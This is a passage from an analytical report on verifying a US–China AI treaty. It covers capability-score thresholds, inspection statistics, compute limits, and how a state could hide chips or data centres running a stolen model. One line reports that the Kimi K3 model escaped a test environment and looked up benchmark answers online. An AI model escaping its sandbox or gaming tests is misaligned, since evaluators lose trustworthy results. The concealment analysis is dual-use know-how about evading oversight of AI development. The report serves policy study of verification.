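A model's score can also change after its release. By November, Epoch was listing Astra at 169 instead of 166. That month Epoch also switched to a new statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But under the formula, a perfect test score would imply unlimited ability, so an analyst has to replace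 100 percent with something slightly lower. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the choice of replacement can affect the results. An agreement would have to fix the tests and the method, because otherwise a statistical correction could put a lawful model over the threshold.

### Why the line moves

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. For models without a reasoning stage, the rate was 6 points a year. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single result.

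If a treaty took two years to negotiate, the record would rise by about 28 points at that rate. A limit set just above the best model when talks began would be far below the best model by the time the treaty came into force. For example, the first model to reach 155 was GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. By early August 2026, Epoch's table included at least 16 models at or above that score, and the record is now 19 points higher.

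A given level of ability also gets cheaper over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a level, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year after two years.

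Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices from 86 providers roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. A state that wants to break an agreement would look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so the estimate of a faster decline is probably more relevant, at least for short questions. As prices fall, a fixed score will cover more users, and small hidden sites will become more useful.

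Open-weight releases make a fixed limit hardest to maintain. Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to pass 155, came out about seven months after GPT-5.2 Pro. That lag is in line with an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that open models were four to seven months behind the best ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

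Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. After Kimi K3's release, the parties to an agreement with a limit of 155 would have had three options. They could ban it at declared sites, which would prevent large-scale use there but leave law-abiding companies with weaker models than criminals have. They could exempt it, but a state could then get around the limit by publishing a model. Or they could raise the limit to 157, but the next release might exceed that too. An agreement with a fixed limit therefore needs a rule on publishing weights, and that rule has to bind countries outside the agreement if it is to last.

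### Room for error

Suppose the limit is 155 on a scale like Epoch's, and a state is running a model with a true score of 160. The inspectors' setup misses 8 points of its ability (about seven months of progress at the recent rate) for the reasons described earlier, so the model scores 152 on average. Individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of 3. Epoch's range for Kimi K3 implies only about 1.5, but inspectors may have fewer tests.

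Call the measured score at which inspectors flag a model the trigger. If the trigger is also 155, the model has to score one standard deviation above its average before they flag it:

P(flag) = P(Z ≥ (155 − 152) / 3) = P(Z ≥ 1) ≈ 16%

Z follows a standard normal distribution. If the parties lowered the trigger to 147, the chance would rise to P(Z ≥ −1.67), or about 95 percent.

But this also affects lawful models. If a lawful model has a true score of 150, and its developer helps the inspectors so much that they miss only 2 points, it scores 148 on average.

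| Trigger | Chance of flagging the violating model | Chance of flagging the lawful model |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 16% | 1% |
| 152 | 50% | 9% |
| 150 | 75% | 25% |
| 147 | 95% | 63% |

A lower trigger can do harm because the number of points inspectors miss varies between models. If they missed the same 8 points of every model, the parties could safely subtract 8 from the limit. In this example, the developer that helped the inspectors is more likely to face a false accusation because it helped, so a treaty with a lower trigger would discourage developers from helping.

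A more precise test can make violations harder to catch. If inspectors halve the standard deviation to 1.5 and leave the trigger at 155, the chance of flagging the violating model falls from 16 to 2 percent, because its score is less likely to exceed the trigger by luck. The same improvement helps with a trigger of 150, where inspectors would flag the violating model 91 percent of the time and the lawful one 9 percent. Better elicitation helps with either trigger. If inspectors miss 4 points of the violating model's capability instead of 8, they flag it 63 percent of the time even with a trigger of 155 and the original standard deviation of 3.

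Inspectors could also test in two stages. A score of 147 would lead only to a second round with more time and more fine-tuning, and a score of 155 in that round would count as a flag. Suppose the second round reduces the gap to 2 points for the violating model and to zero for the lawful one. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, inspectors would flag the violating model about 80 percent of the time and the lawful one about 3 percent. Most lawful models close to the line would have to go through a second round, but their developers may accept that more readily than an accusation.

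The choice of questions affects the error too. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test is most sensitive when its questions match the model's ability. With the slope of 0.1 from the earlier example, the standard error on 1,000 independent questions is about 0.6 points if the model gets each one right half the time, and about 2.3 points if they are so easy that it gets 98 percent right. Epoch spreads its benchmarks over a wide range of difficulty to compare many models. Inspectors would do better to concentrate their questions near the limit, though they would then need new ones whenever the limit moved.

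### Limits on computation

A limit on training computation avoids most of these problems. Developers can calculate in advance whether they will exceed it, and the result doesn't depend on the inspectors' skill or on whether the model performs as well as it can when tested. But the same amount of computation can produce very different models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 129 on Epoch's index. Two models from 2025 score higher, DeepSeek-R1 at about 140 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 141. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, gives their training compute as about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would therefore catch Llama but miss the two stronger models.

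MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would catch all three. It would also ban training another Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and scores only 125. MIRI's researchers accept bans like this because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse.

A strict limit can still become outdated, perhaps sooner than the threefold yearly improvement cited in the draft suggests. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much faster rate among developers catching up to a level others have already reached. One version of its analysis gives 44-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 15 months instead of four years. The estimate depends on uncertain figures for how much computation each model used. Some of the improvement may also come from distillation, which is only possible when another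 developer is ahead.

A computation limit also cannot separate the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they share a base model and leaving some material out of the training data makes little difference to the number of operations.

| Threshold | Dangerous models it can miss | Harmless models it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | A specialist with a low general score | A strong general model without dangerous skills |
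| Distance behind the best | Any model that the frontier has left behind | Any model close to the best |
| Specific dangerous ability | A model with a danger that nobody tests for | A model that does better on the test than in practice |
| Training computation | Stolen, distilled or efficiently trained models | A large model with inefficient training |

### Developers' own definitions

Most of the capability thresholds that AI companies have written for themselves are too vague for negotiators to copy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

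All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. In most policies, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several developers use a relative threshold, judging their risk in comparison with competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

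The grades measure what companies put in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. Companies have also revised their policies since 2025. But inspectors from a rival state could use only what is in writing, and they would need a test, a score and a person who decides.

National law has not filled the gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers write their own frameworks and has government bodies check their claims. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's flexibility, arguing that rules made too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. This approach is reasonable for a state regulating its own companies, but two rival governments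 would find it harder to accept because each would suspect the other of interpreting the vague parts in its own favor.

### Disputes over a result

A government whose model scores above the limit has good reason to challenge the test, and it could start with the choice of questions. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score", which measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, not skill at hacking or building weapons. An American agency may want to know this, but China would hardly accept it in a joint test. Even if both sides use the same formula, their results may not be comparable. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. The parties would have to agree on a list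 of tests before either side knew how its models would score.

Another likely complaint is that leaked questions can raise a lawful model's score. In Zhu's price study, leaving out benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move his estimate of the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. Leaks would therefore hardly affect a rule that covers the five best models, but they might affect a limit of 155 or a distance of 10 points. Models can also find the answers themselves. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

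The language of a test can affect the score because a model may do better in the language that dominates its training data, and translation can make a question harder or easier. Inspectors could test in both Chinese and English and take the higher score, but this increases false alarms. With a trigger of 150, the lawful model from the earlier example has a 25 percent chance of being flagged on one test, and a 44 percent chance if it takes two independent tests and only the higher score counts. The parties would have to allow for this when they set the trigger.

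The parties could also disagree about tools and safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A host would prefer inspectors to test the version with safeguards, but they should test without them because a government that controls the servers could remove any safeguards that are separate from the weights. Inspectors should also let the model use any tool that the host's own engineers could easily supply, such as a search engine or standard hacking software.

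Finally, a host may argue that a high score doesn't mean much in practice, and there is some evidence for this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This objection is stronger against a general score than against a test in which the model breaks into a network.

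### Leading and trailing states

The same limit can restrict one country much more than another. In early August 2026, Epoch's table listed 16 models at or above 155, of which 14 were American and two were Chinese. The four models above 160 were all American. A limit of 160 at that time would have required the United States to withdraw its four best models, while China could have kept improving its own until they reached the limit.

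A leading state would prefer a limit above its current models, or a rule that keeps other states behind it. For example, if no other state may come within 10 points of the best model, the leader keeps its advantage permanently. A trailing state would see such a treaty as directed against it and would have no reason to sign. It would prefer a fixed limit that both states can reach, which would leave them equal. MIRI's draft acknowledges that its agreement would give up the American lead. MIRI's researchers think this is worth it because they consider the alternative, a race to superintelligence, more dangerous for everyone.

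A relative threshold is easier to accept if it only decides which models get inspected. The leader would then face the most inspections, and the trailing state would learn what the newest models can do, which might reassure it. However, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a state with an advantage may refuse to cooperate if the work could improve its rival's AI more than its own. Inspections could have this effect because inspectors who learn the best ways to bring out a model's abilities could use those methods on their own country's models.

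Limits on specific abilities may be the easiest place to start, particularly for biological weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. But Bucknall and colleagues note that tests in this field can contain secret information about the weapons, so each side may hesitate to show the other its questions. Hacking is harder to restrict because both governments have uses for it. The ability to do AI research may be the hardest to restrict, because the leading companies now depend on AI to develop their next models.

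### Who rules on a contested score

MIRI's draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI's researchers want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, and they expect it to admit other powerful states later. Two members can respond quickly when they agree, but if one accuses the other, no majority can settle the dispute. Smaller countries would also be bound by limits they had no vote on.

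The parties could have laboratories measure the model and leave the council to decide on the consequences. Whether a model scored above 155 under the agreed procedure is a technical question that three laboratories could answer, one from each side and one from a third country. If each tests the model independently and the middle score counts, a trigger of 150 flags the violating model from the earlier example 84 percent of the time instead of 75, and the lawful one 16 percent instead of 25. Using the middle score also prevents either side's laboratory from deciding the result alone.

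A host also needs some protection against an unfair test. The Open Skies Treaty allows members to make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe the observed country's right to inspect the aircraft beforehand and check that it carries only the agreed sensors, with the agreed resolution. A host could similarly inspect the test software before it runs to confirm that it uses the agreed tools and budget, without seeing the secret questions.

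The rule for changing the limit may matter as much as the limit. If it stays at 155 until both sides agree to raise it, either government can keep it there by refusing, and more models will exceed it every year. If it rises by 14 points a year unless both agree to stop it, either government can keep it rising by refusing, and after a few years it may permit models that neither side would have accepted at the start. Negotiators who can't agree on a number could still agree on a date when the limit expires, which would force both governments to review the latest tests and decide again.

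## Computers that inspectors do not know about

Every check described so far takes place on machines that inspectors can reach. If a state steals a model and runs it on undeclared chips, the tests and network taps at its declared sites could all work perfectly and reveal nothing about the stolen copy. How much this matters depends on how many chips the stolen model needs and how many a state can hide.

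### Running one copy

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, which is enough for the model and leaves about 280 gigabytes for the text it is processing. At 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on eight H100s.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sets 16 H100-equivalents as the most anyone may keep outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident, but that would stop anyone from linking unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model.

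A developer could get around the original limit by spreading training over thousands of small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes closing this gap by also limiting each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. According to MIRI, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites.

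The new limit does little about a stolen model, which needs only 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes. Running a finished model is also easier to spread across sites than training one. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, which gives inspectors a chance to trace one site from another. Copies of a finished model can run separately without exchanging anything.

The rule of thumb of 2N operations per token gives a rough idea of how much one copy could do. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A trillion-weight model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the ceiling is 3,200 tokens a second. If the chips reach a quarter of that in practice, the rate is 800 tokens a second. This is a calculated estimate, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

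At 800 tokens a second, a single copy of the stolen model would generate about 69 million tokens a day. The British and American testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at their simulated network attack, so the copy could make about 20 such attempts a month. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, it would complete about two attacks a month, though probably fewer against defended networks. Even this rate would be useful to an intelligence agency with a short list of targets.

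### Running enough copies to matter

A state would need far more than one copy of a stolen model to supply a whole economy with it, attack thousands of networks at once, or run a large automated research laboratory. The table extends the same calculation to bigger sites.

| H100s | Copies of the model | Tokens per day | Attack attempts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 69 million | 20 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 4.3 billion | 1,300 |
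| 10,000 | 625 | 43 billion | 13,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 430 billion | 130,000 |

For comparison, The Washington Times (2025) described a data centre on the seabed off the Chinese island of Hainan that supports assistants based on DeepSeek's models. It could reportedly handle about 7,000 conversations a second, or 600 million a day, which would be enough for a national service. If each conversation needed 500 tokens from the trillion-weight model, the total would be 3.5 million tokens a second, which would take 70,000 H100s at 50 tokens a second per chip.

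This figure is probably too high for many current models. A mixture-of-experts model that used a twentieth of its weights for each token might provide the same service with as few as 3,500 H100s, if memory did not slow them down. A national service could therefore need anywhere from a few thousand chips to several tens of thousands, and the number will fall as inference becomes more efficient. It is harder to determine whether a state could hide that many chips.

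### How small a site observers can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory try to find the size at which each detection method stops working. They considered sites of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and looked for what would distinguish each from an ordinary building. The best clue visible from above is the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
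|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

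Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. They cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from one program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses do not establish a lower limit on the size of site that can be detected, and an intelligence agency with better images might find smaller sites. The range for hidden sites is even less certain, because there is little research on deliberate concealment.

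Better chips will also make the same building more powerful. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. A 10-megawatt site with the same mix of chips would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. If observers still could not detect sites smaller than 10 megawatts in 2028, they could miss almost three times as much computing at each site as they could today.

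### How much a state could keep back

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimated how much of the world's AI computing China could divert to a secret project without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China started a year before the deal and both governments were competent. Its 80 percent range was 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

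The 0.1 percent figure, which people sometimes quote by itself, is the optimistic end of the range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project. The secret project in the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000.

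The AI Futures Project estimates the total for a whole country, whereas the much smaller range in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 to 100,000, is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for a single site that could escape detection. Twenty hidden sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would reach the bottom of the Plan A range.

The scenario is also set in a world with about ten times as much computing. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If these are H100-equivalents, 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the total would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips, which overlaps with their range for a single concealed site.

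The standard of evidence differs too. A satellite analyst only has to notice a suspicious building, but the AI Futures Project asks whether the United States would have unambiguous proof. American intelligence could discover a Chinese project that China could still plausibly deny. But Plan A assumes that the United States carries out the group's recommended policies well. With worse preparation, the share that escapes could exceed 1.4 percent.

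Neither estimate is based on a real attempt to hide a data centre from inspectors. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which could run about 600 copies of the stolen model. The computing power at the bottom of the Plan A range would be enough for about 12,500 copies.

### Following the chips

Inspectors could start with the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors recorded every new chip as it left the factory and tracked it to a declared site, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

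Inspectors have watched factories this closely before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But chips are much smaller than missiles, and far more of them leave the factory. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If half a percent of those went missing, they could supply a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

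Chips already sold are the larger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Even when the owner is known, the records may not show which building the chips are in.

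Smuggling can make the records very inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Second, it estimated the size of the resale market in China from the number of dealers and their typical sales. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI puts at between 10 and 80 percent.

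China could declare smuggled chips to inspectors when it joined an agreement, but these are the easiest chips to leave out because the manufacturer's records list them in another country.

Investigators can find such gaps in several ways. Epoch AI discusses the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. Trade statistics can also help. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

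Even small chip purchases can appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. If all 56 were H100s, they would be enough for three copies of the trillion-weight model. A secret programme would presumably keep its purchases out of public records.

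### Looking for the building

Analysts can search satellite images for data centres without any state's permission. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, then confirm what they see with building permits and company documents, as Epoch AI does for its public map of data centres. The sites on the map are large and visible, and account for about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Epoch AI warns that some data centres are too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together have a lot of computing power (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

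A state that expects satellite surveillance can make its data centres harder to spot. It might put the chips inside a factory that already has cooling towers, or put them underwater. A data centre off Hainan is about 30 yards below the surface, where seawater can carry away the heat, so there may be little cooling equipment to photograph.

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Most offices and shops use less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. But smelters, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the host's electricity companies to provide honest data, and the host could avoid the grid by generating its own power.

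Network traffic is an even weaker clue. The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and a host can disconnect the building from the internet. A hidden copy of a finished model sends out little data. At about four bytes per token, the 16 chips in the first example would produce around 3 kilobytes of text a second, which is less data than an ordinary phone call uses.

Sensors that detect vibrations from fans and compressors might reveal an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

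People who know about a hidden site may report it even if technical monitoring fails to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year. With 50 people over three years, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. With five people, it is 26 percent. MIRI relies on this effect against distributed training, which would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites. Such reports offer much less protection against a single server maintained by a few trusted officers. A state can also choose people who are unlikely to talk, or threaten those who might.

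Intelligence agencies would have to combine all these clues. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that US agencies learn where foreign rivals keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it, much as the agencies track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IFP argues that if governments made a deal before better verification technology was ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the verification.

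Several Cold War treaties protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to conceal what the satellites were meant to observe. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. An AI agreement could include similar clauses. Building a data centre under a false roof would then be a violation, regardless of what its chips were used for.

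### Inspections on demand

Once a suspicious site has been found, inspectors have to look inside it. A challenge inspection is one that a party to an agreement can demand at a site the host has not declared. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives members this right, and the host cannot refuse.

By 2021, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. The United States and its allies launched airstrikes a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

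Syria also shows that weapons can stay hidden while inspectors work at declared sites. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. In May 2026, after a change of government, inspectors found extensive documents and undeclared munitions there, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). By September, the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

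Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. A government may also fear that it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, or that it will have to reveal its sources. They propose automatic triggers. An unexplained jump in a building's power consumption, for example, would lead to an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would help only with sites large enough to produce such a signal.

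Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could each inspect sites at random as well as sites they suspect. A random inspection does not require an accusation, so the two governments might use this right more readily than members of the chemical weapons treaty have used theirs. But both might be cautious, because each would know that the other could respond with demands of its own.

Inspectors need to get into a site faster for AI than for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, although they can monitor vehicles leaving it. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 eight-chip servers and a large cooling plant, which would be hard to remove in that time. Two servers running a stolen model would fit in a van, and the host could erase the weights in minutes. The inspectors would then find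 only $500,000 worth of chips that MIRI's draft allows anyone to own.

### Judging a model by its effects

If inspectors cannot find the computers, governments might still notice the model's effects. A state that used a much better model throughout its economy would probably produce better software, new drugs or cheaper goods, and its companies and customers would talk about them. Building large numbers of robots or new weapons would require factories. These effects take time to appear, and outsiders would have to distinguish them from ordinary progress and from the effects of legal AI, but wider use would be harder to hide.

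Cyber operations leave less reliable evidence. Skilled human hackers can do the same damage to a single network, but a sudden increase in attacks on many networks, all using previously unknown flaws, would suggest that someone has a capable model. The increase would not show which model was used or where it was running. IFP notes that the systems needed to track AI-driven campaigns across thousands of targets do not yet exist. It proposes that internet, cloud, financial and security companies share data to build them.

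When many organisations discover that they have suffered similar attacks, investigators could compare the code and the timing, and perhaps test known models to see which can find the same flaws. A careful state would make this difficult by attacking a few valuable targets slowly. With one copy of the model and 20 attempts a month, it could not do much else.

Secret AI research would probably leave the fewest visible signs. A hidden laboratory could use a stolen model to design experiments, write training code and improve the model, and none of the results would have to leave the building. The final product is another file of weights that fits on a disk. Research can also use a lot of computing power without any customers noticing. IFP reports that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve current ones commercially.

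Some outside evidence would remain. Well-known researchers might stop publishing or move to an unfamiliar employer, so several proposals would monitor where researchers work. Such monitoring becomes less useful as AI does more of the research, because the laboratory needs fewer people. The first clear sign might come when the state uses the improved model, which is too late for an agreement meant to prevent its development.

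### Whether inspecting declared sites still helps

Supporters of inspections can reply that inspectors do not have to find every hidden chip. If they monitor 99 percent of the world's AI computing, anyone who breaks the agreement in secret has only the remaining 1 percent to use. The AI Futures Project relies on this argument in Plan A. The secret project in that plan has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open projects use roughly 100 million for research and development, which is half of the world's total and 200 times as many as the secret project has.

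This is a strong argument against secret training from scratch. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three and a half months to train the 400-billion-weight model in the first section, and almost three years for a run ten times as large. By then, declared developers with hundreds of thousands of chips might be far ahead, and there would have been almost three years for a worker to report the site or a satellite to spot it.

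The host could speed this up by splitting the work. Declared sites would use permitted models to generate large amounts of text, and this work would look like ordinary inference and pass every replay. The hidden site would then only have to train on the text. Generating data and practice attempts can take up much of the computing in reinforcement learning, so the hidden chips would achieve more than they could alone. Inspectors might notice an unusual amount of output with no obvious customer, but they would need to know where the text went as well as which model wrote it.

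The argument is much weaker against the use of a stolen model, because the thief has skipped training, which needs most of the computing. Reducing the thief's hidden chips from 10,000 to 100 would leave enough to run six copies of the model instead of 625. That would rule out a national service but not a campaign against a few dozen important networks. To prevent the thief from running even one copy, inspectors would have to find almost every pair of servers in the country.

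The thief could also improve the model through post-training. At the usual chip speed, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ operations in about seven hours, while 16 would take six months. Denying the thief most of its chips would therefore slow post-training considerably, though a patient government may accept even a six-month wait.

Limiting the thief to a small site still prevents some of the worst outcomes. The thief could not easily supply an army, replace a large workforce or run a research laboratory with tens of thousands of AI agents. Other states would also have far more computing power to defend themselves, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before the thief can exploit them.

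How well that defence works depends partly on the agreement. If the agreement doesn't limit capability, a stolen frontier model soon falls behind. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, so lawful developers in both countries might match the stolen model within a year. If the agreement holds everyone else below a capability threshold, a stolen model above it could stay ahead for as long as it remains hidden. The parties could reduce this advantage by licensing a few models above the threshold for defensive work, but the weights of those models could also be stolen.
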